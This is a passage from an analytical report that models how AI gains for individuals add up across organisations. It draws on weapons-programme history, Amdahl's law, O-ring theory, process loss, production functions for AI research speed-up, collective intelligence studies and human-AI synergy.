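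Harmful projects follow the same pattern, and AI's effect depends on which rungs of the CSIS ladder the actor still lacks. AI can explain how to enrich uranium, for example, but cannot supply centrifuges. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025), who argue that AI may therefore help nuclear proliferation most in states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. The height of the gate represents only how hard an outcome is for a given actor to reach, not how bad it would be.

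How much people gain from AI also varies between individuals. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Insiders may gain little knowledge, but they can get around the identity checks and monitoring that stop outsiders, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective against them.

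Chan and colleagues warn against applying an uplift figure from one kind of user to another. They recommend measuring uplift separately for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, and reporting the results for each type of user. An evaluator can use these results to see which stages AI improves for an organisation, then check whether it already has someone who does those stages well.

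### What past weapons programmes lacked

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, examines past biological weapons programmes, including those of the Soviet Union, the United States and Iraq. She argues that these programmes needed more than materials and written instructions, because much of the skill was tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. This knowledge tended to stay with the teams that had developed it. When the Soviet programme moved work to a new plant, the plant needed several years and experienced people from the original sites to make established procedures work.

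On this account, management largely determines whether such knowledge accumulates. Staff have to stay long enough to learn, work closely with people in other specialities and be able to discuss what went wrong. Secrecy makes all of this harder. A secret programme divides its work into compartments, so the person who could have spotted an error may never see it. Dividing the work therefore helps only if somebody can put the parts back together. Such a programme also cannot recruit openly or consult outsiders.

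The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-studied case outside a state. It had thousands of members, a lot of money and trained scientists. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of its weapons programmes for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They concluded that the biological programme failed, while the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. The sect's rigid hierarchy helped its leaders start and fund the work quickly, but it distorted how the work developed and how they assessed it. Even expecting a police raid disrupted the programmes, but accidents and failures did not persuade the sect to stop.

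The two programmes had the same leaders and the same need for secrecy, so poor organisation alone cannot explain why one did so much better than the other. The tasks and the skills of the people assigned to them must also have mattered. This is a good reason to state O and Y together rather than rate an organisation as simply capable or incapable.

The historical evidence is limited because there have been few programmes, secrecy hides many of the details, and all of these cases predate modern AI. Chan and colleagues cite a recent analysis arguing that tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people think, and that current models can guide a user accurately through a demanding laboratory procedure. The Active Site trial provides evidence against this, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. Neither source establishes what would happen in a group with some experience.

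AI could weaken some organisational barriers but not others. If a model can answer questions that once required a specialist, a secret group can stay smaller, with fewer people to recruit, coordinate and keep quiet. But a model would not make frightened staff report failures to a leader who punishes them. An evaluator testing whether AI helps an organisation like Aum would have to include that kind of management in O, which few tests do.

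### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The probabilities p and q apply to one organisation, but the total risk also depends on how many organisations try. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built a simple model of this trade-off in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020). An actor has to pass a chain of N steps to cause harm. If n actors of the same kind try once each, and each has a chance s of passing any one step, the expected number of successes is:

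expected successes = n × s^N

In the full model, actors vary continuously in power. Weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare, and the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. Sandberg and Nelson found that when the chain of steps is long, the perpetrator is likely to be a powerful actor. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

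An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 lone amateurs with a 30% chance of passing each step, 100 organised groups with a 60% chance and 10 large programmes with a 90% chance. The last column shows the results if AI raises these chances to 40%, 70% and 95%.

| Actors | Expected successes, 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 10 steps, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lone amateurs | 900 | 24 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
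| 100 organised groups | 36 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 large programmes | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

With ten steps, AI multiplies the amateurs' expected successes by about 18 and the programmes' by only 1.7, but the programmes add more successes than the amateurs, and the organised groups add almost as many as the programmes. A trial of lone amateurs would not detect any of this, because each amateur's chance of completing the chain rises only from about 6 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If AI instead removed five of the ten steps without helping with the rest, the amateurs' expected successes would rise from 0.06 to 24, making them the main danger.

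Steps are rarely equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step limits an actor most. If only one amateur in 100,000 could pass a particular step, the expected number of successes among 10,000 amateurs would be at most 0.1, even if AI guaranteed success at every other step. A threshold for lone novices should therefore depend heavily on whether AI helps with that step.

The model greatly simplifies real organisations by reducing each actor to a single level of power. By that measure, Aum, with its money and scientists, should have done better in biology than it did. The model also treats the steps as independent, whereas bad management can damage all of them at once. It is most useful to an evaluator for showing that the claim also needs an estimate of how many organisations of type O exist and might try.

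## Calculating how individual gains add up across an organisation

How much an organisation gains from AI depends on how much AI improves each person's work and on how the pieces of work fit together. Some jobs are a fixed series of stages, and some fail entirely if one step fails. People in groups also lose time to coordination, and they can move their hours to other tasks when AI makes one task quicker. Each case has its own formula. Depending on the formula and the figures used in it, coding eight times faster can make the whole organisation 1.2, 1.8 or 2.8 times as productive.

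### Stages that take a fixed share of the time

The simplest formula comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, argued that linking many processors would speed up computers less than enthusiasts hoped. About 40% of the instructions in a typical run were housekeeping that had to happen in sequence. Even if engineers cut this overhead by half or slightly more, it would limit the machine to five to seven times its ordinary speed. The paper contains no equations, but the formula that grew out of it is now known as Amdahl's law. With the letters changed from the version that Saylor Academy teaches in its online courses, it is:

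U = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

Here β is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, g is how many times faster that part becomes, and U is how many times faster the whole becomes. If half the work becomes eight times faster, U is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.78. U cannot exceed 1/(1 − β), which is 2 in this case, however large g becomes. The same calculation applies to the ten-week project at the start of this report, where β is 0.4 and g is 2.

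The result depends heavily on β. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, Frederick Brooks allotted a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. On that schedule, coding eight times faster makes the whole project only 1.17 times faster. When AI speeds up several stages, the evaluator divides each stage's share by its speed-up, adds the results and divides 1 by the total. If AI also made testing twice as fast, the whole project would be 1.66 times faster.

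Amdahl's law applies when the job is fixed, the stages follow one another and nobody starts the next project until this one is finished. But many organisations overlap their projects. Suppose the drafters in the ten-week project begin a new draft as soon as they finish the last, but the testers can handle only one draft every six weeks. The group then finishes a project every six weeks with or without AI, and faster drafting only makes untested drafts pile up faster.

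### Chains in which every step must succeed

Amdahl's law is about time, but a claim about an organisation usually also concerns its chance of success. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considered work in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Leaving out the terms for capital and output per worker, which do not matter here, the formula is:

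P = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

When a process needs every step to succeed and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. A process with ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success will succeed 35% of the time. If AI raises one step to 99%, the overall chance rises only to 38%, compared with 90% if AI raises all ten.

The same help adds more in an organisation that is already good at everything else. Raising one step's success rate from 90% to 99% adds 3.5 percentage points to the success rate of the whole task when the other nine steps are at 90%, but 8.2 points when they are at 99%. Kremer used this property to explain why firms tend to put highly skilled workers together. A safety evaluator who runs a trial with mediocre teams can therefore underestimate how many percentage points a strong team would gain.

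Kremer defines a worker's skill as the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. A skill of 95% can therefore mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. These are equivalent for a firm that cares about average output, but very different when a threshold depends on whether something works at all. Only figures that measure the chance of ruin or success belong in the formula for P.

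The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. Checking can relax the second assumption. In one variant of Kremer's model, workers can notice a fault between stages and stop working on the defective item. If they also have time to try again, a step with a 90% chance of success will succeed within two attempts 99% of the time. A group that could check and retry all ten steps would reach about 90% overall without AI.

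Time that AI frees at one step can improve the work at another. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* adds a worker with a fixed amount of time to Kremer's model, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends longer on the rest. Suppose a worker divides the day between two tasks, with an 80% chance of success at each. Both must succeed, so the overall chance is 64%. AI then takes over one task, also with an 80% chance of success. The worker now spends the full day on the other task, which raises the chance of success there to 90% and the overall chance to 72%. A test that compared the AI with the worker on the automated task would show no gain.

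### The cost of working together

Both formulas assume that work passes from one person to another at no cost. In practice groups often achieve less than their members could. The psychologist Ivan Steiner's equation for this, as *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives it, is:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

*Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) illustrates process loss with an invented rope-pulling example. One person pulls 100 kg on average, so a group of four has a potential of 400 kg. The group pulls only 105 kg, so its process loss is 295 kg. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck also follow later researchers in adding a term for process gains, since people sometimes do better in a group than alone.

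How to calculate the potential depends on the task. In an additive task, such as pulling a rope, it is the sum of what the members can do. In a disjunctive task, where the group has to pick one answer, it is the best member's performance. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, it is the weakest member's. Suppose three people would score 4, 6 and 10 alone, and AI raises the weakest from 4 to 7:

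| Task | Group's potential without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 20 | 23 |
| Disjunctive | 10 | 10 |
| Conjunctive | 4 | 6 |

A gain in potential helps a group only if the group uses it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment in which three-person US Air Force crews solved a problem together. Crews failed to adopt the right answer about one time in ten when the pilot, who had the highest status, had found it beforehand, and one time in three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. An AI system that helped gunners find more right answers would probably have helped those crews less than one that helped pilots as much.

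Process loss also tends to grow with the size of the group. Brooks points out that if everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 links. Three people have 3 links, five have 10 and ten have 45. Newcomers also need training, which takes time from the people who already know the work. Brooks describes a three-person project with two months left and nine person-months of work remaining. The manager adds two people, and one experienced member spends a month training them while the other two carry on. Five people then start the last month with at least seven person-months of work left, so the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined.

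The number of links can be turned into a rough formula for output, although Brooks does not do this. If each colleague takes up a share c of a person's time, a group of n people does the work of n × (1 − c(n − 1)) people working without interruption. If c is 5%, five people do the work of four, ten do the work of 5.5 and fifteen do the work of only 4.5.

If AI doubles what each person produces in the time left after coordination, five people with AI do the work of eight people who spend no time coordinating. That is 45% more than ten people produce without AI. Output per person nearly triples because the smaller group also spends less time coordinating. A single-user test would show only a doubling. This matters for secret projects, which have other reasons to stay small.

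AI agents can add links as well as remove them. If each of the five people directs one agent that no one else deals with, the group has 15 links. If all five people and five agents have to coordinate with one another, it has 45. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that let AI carry out several neighbouring steps in a row. In the model, productivity does not rise in proportion to the quality of the AI. One likely reason is that a slightly more reliable system can eliminate several handovers to people at once.

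### When people shift their time between tasks

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job, but people often change what they do when part of their work gets faster. A researcher who can code eight times faster may run more experiments instead of finishing the same ones early. Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula that calculates the quantity of output from the quantities of inputs.

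Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, used production functions to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers achieve with coding agents. The starting point was the company's report, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = C^β × X^(1 − β)

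Y is research output, C is the amount of code, X is the amount of everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. C and X are relative to their old levels, so both start at 1. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people suggested when asked, and assumes that AI does not help with anything except code. In a Cobb-Douglas function the best division of time stays the same when coding gets faster. X therefore stays at 1 while C rises to 8:

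U = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

AI is then as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. This is well above the 1.78 from Amdahl's law because extra code has some value here even when nothing else increases.

How much value it has is uncertain, so Kwa also used a more general function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

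The elasticity σ measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. When σ is close to zero they are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is large they are like butter and margarine. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most, two equations follow:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

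M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

The amount of code increased by a factor of M = 8. Kwa could not observe g, the speed-up per hour of coding, but for each value of σ, only one g is consistent with that increase, and that g determines U.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher output (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
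| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At σ = 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work, so researchers cut coding from 50% of their time to 17%. To write eight times as much code in about a third of the hours, they must code about 23 times as fast. The other work gets 83% of their time, so X rises to 1.66, and U is 1/(0.5/8 + 0.5/1.66), or 2.75. At σ = 2, code can replace much of the other work, so researchers spend 83% of their time coding and need to code only 4.8 times as fast. X falls to about a third of its old level, but the extra code more than makes up for this, and U is 2.91.

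Kwa shows why the results are so close by working out how U changes when σ moves slightly away from 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1)

The term −ln M appears because people put more hours into coding when σ is higher, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. The term (ln M)²/2 appears because any given speed-up is worth more when σ is higher. The two terms cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.39. At M = 8 the bracket is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes U by about 2%.

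This is a coincidence specific to an eightfold increase in code. If contributors wrote 40 times as much code, the same equations would give a U of 3.6 at σ = 0.5 and 11 at σ = 2. The estimate also depends on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI, and Kwa admits substantial uncertainty about it. For an eightfold increase, the Cobb-Douglas estimate is exactly 2 if β is one-third, and 1.41 if β is Brooks's one-sixth.

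The count of code does rule out a very low σ. At σ = 0, researchers could at most double their code before the rest of their work held them back, so they would have no use for eight times as much. Kwa also rejects σ = 0.3, because it would mean Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

### From researcher output to the pace of research

AI research also needs computing power, or compute, to run experiments. Kwa takes a formula for this from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

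speed of research = L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is the multiplier on researchers' effective speed, and K is the multiplier on compute for experiments. If compute stays the same (K = 1), a U of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. L has to measure the speed of researchers rather than their number, because Greenblatt considers multiplying the workforce much less useful than speeding it up.

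This step is less certain than the last. Greenblatt thinks exponents for labour anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 are somewhat plausible, which would put the result between 1.37 and 2.07. The formula is also Cobb-Douglas, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate that elasticity from the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and a figure indistinguishable from zero when they counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of the best models.

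With Greenblatt's weights and no extra compute, an elasticity of 2.58 would make research 1.92 times as fast, and an elasticity of zero would give no acceleration. Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both estimates, which rest on 27 observations and an assumed ratio between compute for research and compute for training. Kwa could do without the elasticity between code and other work because the amount of code was known, but there is no similar observation here.

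Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research on better methods and the rest to larger training runs. If only the research goes 1.77 times faster, AI progress as a whole goes about 1.5 times faster.

### Objections to the estimate

The eightfold figure counts lines of code, and AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4. Kwa replies that output per contributor was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and that newer models are not much wordier. The later rise from 2.5 to 8 should therefore be mostly real. But the first rise, to 2.5, could still reflect longer code. If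 it did so entirely, the real increase would be 3.2 and the Cobb-Douglas estimate 1.79.

Another objection is that much of the new code is barely useful, like the dashboard in METR's survey report. A CES function partly allows for this, because each extra line is worth less than the one before. Kwa adds that AI speeds people up by less than 25 times on such tasks. If new code that would take an hour to write by hand were worth less than a twenty-fifth of an hour's ordinary coding, people would do better to write ordinary code by hand. Logically, then, the new code must be worth at least that much, though this is a very low minimum.

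AI may also help less with code where mistakes would be serious. Kwa modelled this by splitting coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes work is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes work. If low-stakes work took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, U is between 2.33 and 2.66. Adding the correction for wordiness lowers U to between 1.84 and 2.08.

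All of these calculations assume that researchers use their time well. Kwa attributes the misjudgements in METR's early trial partly to inexperience, which would not apply at Anthropic, but accepts that coding may have become more fun and that people may do too much of it.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agreed that a doubling was plausible but objected to concluding so much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argued, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. That would lower the Cobb-Douglas estimate from 2.83 to 1.58. Rush also doubted whether the company was counting the right people. Kwa answered that including occasional coders from other departments would lower the average, and that U could be below 2 only if the distortions were very large and AI gave almost no help outside coding. If AI made the other work 1.3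 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

Rush has the stronger argument. A wordiness factor of 1.5 is below the trial's central estimate, and Rush's figures give only 1.8 even with the extra help outside coding. Other estimates are no more certain. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic with Mythos Preview was 1.55. Self-reported gains in value also varied in METR's survey, where METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup.

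### What to measure to choose between the models

Measuring how people divide their time after AI arrives is a good way to test which formula fits. Suppose coding took half the week and became eight times faster. Coding would fall to 11% of the week if each project needs a fixed amount of code, as in Amdahl's law, but would stay at half under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa suggests measuring this at Anthropic. Evaluators need to define the categories of work carefully, because AI creates work that did not exist before. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produce. Some employees now build tools to monitor agents, and an evaluator has to decide whether that counts as coding.

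The speed-up per hour is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours of work on 8% of contributors' days. Epoch AI treats these estimates only as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. Using them as g would therefore exaggerate the gain.

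For chains of steps, the evaluator needs the failure rate at each stage and a record of where each fault began and where somebody caught it. The evaluator can then check these against the overall success rate. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time and failures are independent, about 35% of projects should succeed. If 60% succeed instead, either people are fixing faulty work or the failures tend to occur in the same projects. Improving a single step has a different effect in each case.

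Queues need their own records because a stage can slow down when the stage before it speeds up. For a single reviewer, with work arriving at random and reviews of varying length, a common approximation is:

average time to get through review = t / (1 − b)

Here t is the average length of one review and b is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. If a review takes an hour and the reviewer is busy half the time, a piece of work takes two hours on average, including the wait. If AI then lets colleagues submit 80% more work, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to ten hours. Doubling the original amount of work would make the queue grow without limit. An evaluator could not see this from review times recorded before AI arrived, and so needs to know when each piece of work reached a stage, when somebody started on it and when they finished.

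## Measuring a group's performance rather than its members'

A researcher can test a whole group instead of calculating its output from figures for its members. For example, three people work together on the same problems as other groups and receive one score. That score reflects the time they lose to coordination and anything they gain by combining their skills.

A single task is a weak basis for judging a group, since a team that solves puzzles well may negotiate badly. This is less of a problem when testing individuals. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that people who are good at one kind of mental test are usually good at others, which is why a short IQ test can predict performance at school and in many jobs. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups that are good at one kind of task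 are also usually good at others.

### How a collective intelligence test works

In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made a joint moral judgement, planned a shopping trip with limited resources and typed a difficult text under time pressure. The researchers picked tasks from every part of a standard classification, so that groups had to generate ideas, choose, negotiate and carry out a plan. Each member also took an intelligence test alone. Finally, each group played draughts (checkers) against a computer as the criterion task, a separate task that the other scores should predict if they measure something general.

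The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. If groups that are good at puzzles are usually good at typing and planning too, one factor will explain much of the variation. When every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the share that the first factor explains among k tasks is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

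The average correlation between the five tasks was 0.28, for which the formula gives 42%. The first factor actually explained 43% of the variance, and the next explained only 18%. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor usually explains between 30% and 50%. The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because five uncorrelated tasks would give 20% by the formula, and chance raises the figure in a small sample. By the researchers' own check, a factor had to explain about 28% to stand out from noise.

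They called the factor *c*, for collective intelligence. A group's c score correlated with its result at draughts at 0.52. The members' average intelligence (0.18) and the intelligence of the most intelligent member (0.13) did not significantly predict that result.

In a second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor explained 44% of the variance. This time the criterion was an architectural design task, which 63 people also did alone. Intelligence predicted how well people did alone, but a group's average intelligence did not significantly predict how well the group did.

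Across both studies, c was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and in groups with more women (0.23), mostly because women did better on the eyes test. In the groups that wore recording badges, c was lower where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) provides the largest body of evidence, combining 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. It found strong support for a general factor. How a group worked together was the best predictor of its score, followed by its members' individual skill and the make-up of the group. Woolley co-wrote the paper, which matters because researchers outside her circle of collaborators have often got different results.

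### The dispute over a single factor

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had barely tried. Suppose scores on two unrelated tasks each have a standard deviation of 10 points among groups that try. If a fifth of the groups barely try and score 20 points lower on both tasks, the scores will have a correlation of 0.39, more than the average in Woolley's first study. Crede and Howardson made a similar point about nested data, because groups that share a setting can score similarly for reasons unrelated to ability.

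In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the data supported neither low effort nor members' abilities as an explanation, and that their critics had misread how strongly the factor related to the tasks. They agreed that the measures needed improvement.

Bates and Gupta raised a different objection after three studies with 312 people. They accepted that a common factor existed but found that members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Emotional sensitivity, turn-taking and the share of women had no significant effect. If they are right, a group test mostly measures individual ability, and takes more work than testing people separately. Their tests favoured tasks that resemble ordinary IQ tests, such as word fluency and missing letters, which may explain part of the disagreement. Riedl and colleagues' later results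 partly support their view, since individual skill does predict the group's score there, though less well than the way the group works.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples. Woolley and affiliated researchers had reproduced the c factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across 857 groups, c had a correlation of 0.26 with later criterion tasks (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). If both scores follow a normal distribution, the group with the higher c score in a randomly chosen pair would do better on the later task about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 in the studies that measured it, but three older meta-analyses of ordinary group performance had put it at about 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

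Two studies can report similar percentages for the first factor even when the average correlation between tasks differs. Rowe and colleagues list an independent study by Barlow and Dennis in which 86 groups communicated only by text and the first factor explained 42%. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), by Woolley's team, reported 41% for groups using text chat. Barlow and Dennis used three tasks and Woolley's team used eight, so the formula above implies average correlations of roughly 0.13 and 0.33. Barlow concluded in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that performance depended more on what the task required and how the group communicated than on its members' intelligence.

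The type of task may explain some of the conflict. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a comparison by Graf-Drasch and co-authors found the factor only in well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer. It also notes that the eyes test partly measures vocabulary and that many people score near its maximum. *High-performing teams* (2024), later work by Rowe's team, found that group scores were related to conscientiousness but not to the eyes test, turn-taking or the share of women.

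Woolley and her collaborators have moved away from a single number. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset the same size as the 2021 one and found that the best-fitting model had three components (collective memory, attention and reasoning) with a general factor above them. The model fitted established groups particularly well. However, most of this research studies strangers who spend an hour or two together in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about firms whose staff have worked together for years.

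### Using a battery to measure the effect of AI

Woolley and colleagues hoped that researchers could measure how a new collaboration tool changed a group's c and use that to predict the tool's effect on many other tasks. That prediction is risky for AI because c describes differences between groups rather than the effects of a tool. In their first study, the puzzles and the typing had by far the strongest relationships with c (0.86 and 0.80). A language model can do much of both by itself, so a group with AI might get an excellent c score without becoming any better at negotiating or planning under constraints.

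An evaluator who reports the gain on each task separately can use the battery without settling whether c exists. Suppose AI raises scores by two standard deviations on puzzles and typing, by one on brainstorming, and not at all on the moral judgement and the shopping trip. The average gain is one standard deviation, but the separate gains are more informative because they suggest that an organisation held back by negotiation would gain little.

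The number of tasks on which AI helps is a simple measure of breadth, but it depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. A tool that only writes well would get ten successes from ten writing exercises. Tasks with clear answers are also likely to be overrepresented because they are easier to score. A criterion task unlike any of the chosen tasks is a good check, provided that all groups attempt it under the same conditions as the other tasks.

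### The comparisons a group test needs

A group with AI can outperform a group without it for several reasons, and the evaluator needs more than two conditions to tell them apart. One important condition is the *nominal group*, in which people work separately and a researcher pools their results. It shows what the same people could produce without meeting. The invented scores below are for three people answering multiple-choice questions.

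| Who does the task | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A typical member alone | 50 |
| The best member alone | 62 |
| Nominal group: three people answer separately, then a majority vote | 58 |
| The three people together | 60 |
| AI alone | 70 |
| Nominal group with AI: each person uses it separately, then a majority vote | 68 |
| The three people together, with AI | 72 |

AI raises the group's score from 60 to 72, but AI alone would have scored 70, so discussion and human knowledge add only two points to the AI's score. Without AI, the group does slightly worse than its best member and slightly better than a vote. The group outscores the nominal group by two points without AI and by four with it, which suggests that AI makes discussion a little more worthwhile. A trial that tested only the group with and without AI would measure the 12-point gain but none of these other differences.

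The right way to pool individual results depends on the task. A vote suits questions with fixed options, an average suits numerical estimates, and a count of distinct ideas suits brainstorming. Counting a question as solved if any member solved it is more generous, because a real group also has to recognise the right answer. If three people each have an independent 50% chance of solving a question, at least one will solve it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will solve it only 50% of the time. A real group that scores 70% would therefore beat the majority benchmark but fall short of the any-member one.

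Pooling people's work also reveals when AI has made it more alike, a drawback that individual scores don't measure. Suppose three people each list 10 ideas for a product, and 26 of the 30 are distinct. With AI, each person lists 15, but only 27 of the 45 are distinct. Each person lists 50% more ideas, but the organisation gains only one. Doshi and Hauser found a similar effect in a writing experiment, in which AI improved individual stories but made them more alike.

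The conditions also need equal resources. Comparing three people who have an hour with one quick answer from a model is unfair, because the model could have spent that hour making and checking many attempts. An evaluator who wants to know what an organisation could achieve should let the AI-only condition use as much computing as the organisation could afford.

### Augmentation and synergy

*Augmentation* is how much better people do with AI than without it. *Synergy* is how much better the combination does than either the people or the AI alone, whichever scores higher. In the example, augmentation is 12 points and synergy is 2. If the group with AI had scored 66 instead of 72, augmentation would be 6 points and synergy would be −4.

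That was the usual pattern in early research. Across the 106 studies mentioned earlier, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed in a 2024 meta-analysis, average synergy was −0.23 standard deviations, although people did better with AI than without it. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something showed more promise. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the start and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023, and nearly all of the systems they used are obsolete, so the average is not a forecast for current models, but the comparison is still just as useful.

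Measured synergy is also slightly biased against the combination. If people and AI both have a true score of 70 points and each measured average has a random error of 5 points, the higher measured score will be about 72.8 on average. A combination with a true score of 72 would then appear to show no synergy. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using one set of tasks to decide whether people or AI perform better and another to measure synergy.

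Whether synergy is possible depends partly on whether people and AI make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyses teams that combine a person's answer with a model's according to how confident each is. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. When they agree, the team gives the same answer, so combining their answers can help only when they disagree.

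| | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| How often they disagree | 32% | 8% |
| Team accuracy if it picks at random when they disagree | 80% | 80% |
| Team accuracy if it picks correctly 75% of the time | 88% | 82% |
| Team accuracy if it always picks correctly | 96% | 84% |

The team therefore needs members who make different errors and some way to tell who is right. Synergy becomes much harder to achieve when one member is stronger than the other. If the person is right 70% of the time and the model 90%, with unrelated errors, the team must side with whoever is right in more than 79% of disagreements to beat the model. If the model is right 98% of the time, the team must do so in more than 95%. So a lack of synergy may mean only that the model has become very good, and augmentation may be larger than ever.

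Guo and colleagues derive a critical error correlation above which no such team can win. They report a correlation of 0.94 between their predictions and the accuracy of teams classifying images. The simple formula for the critical value is an approximation that holds near 50% accuracy. At 80% accuracy it gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Evaluators would be safer recording how often people and AI disagree and who is right. The theory also leaves out discussion that produces an answer neither party had at first, which is a large part of why people work in groups.

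In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to that kind of work. Players tried to guess a hidden word and got a score for how close in meaning each guess was. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each later round began with the best guess from the round before. The researchers compared people who played all ten rounds alone, chains of ten different people, chains of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and mixed chains that assigned each round to a person or to Gemini at random.

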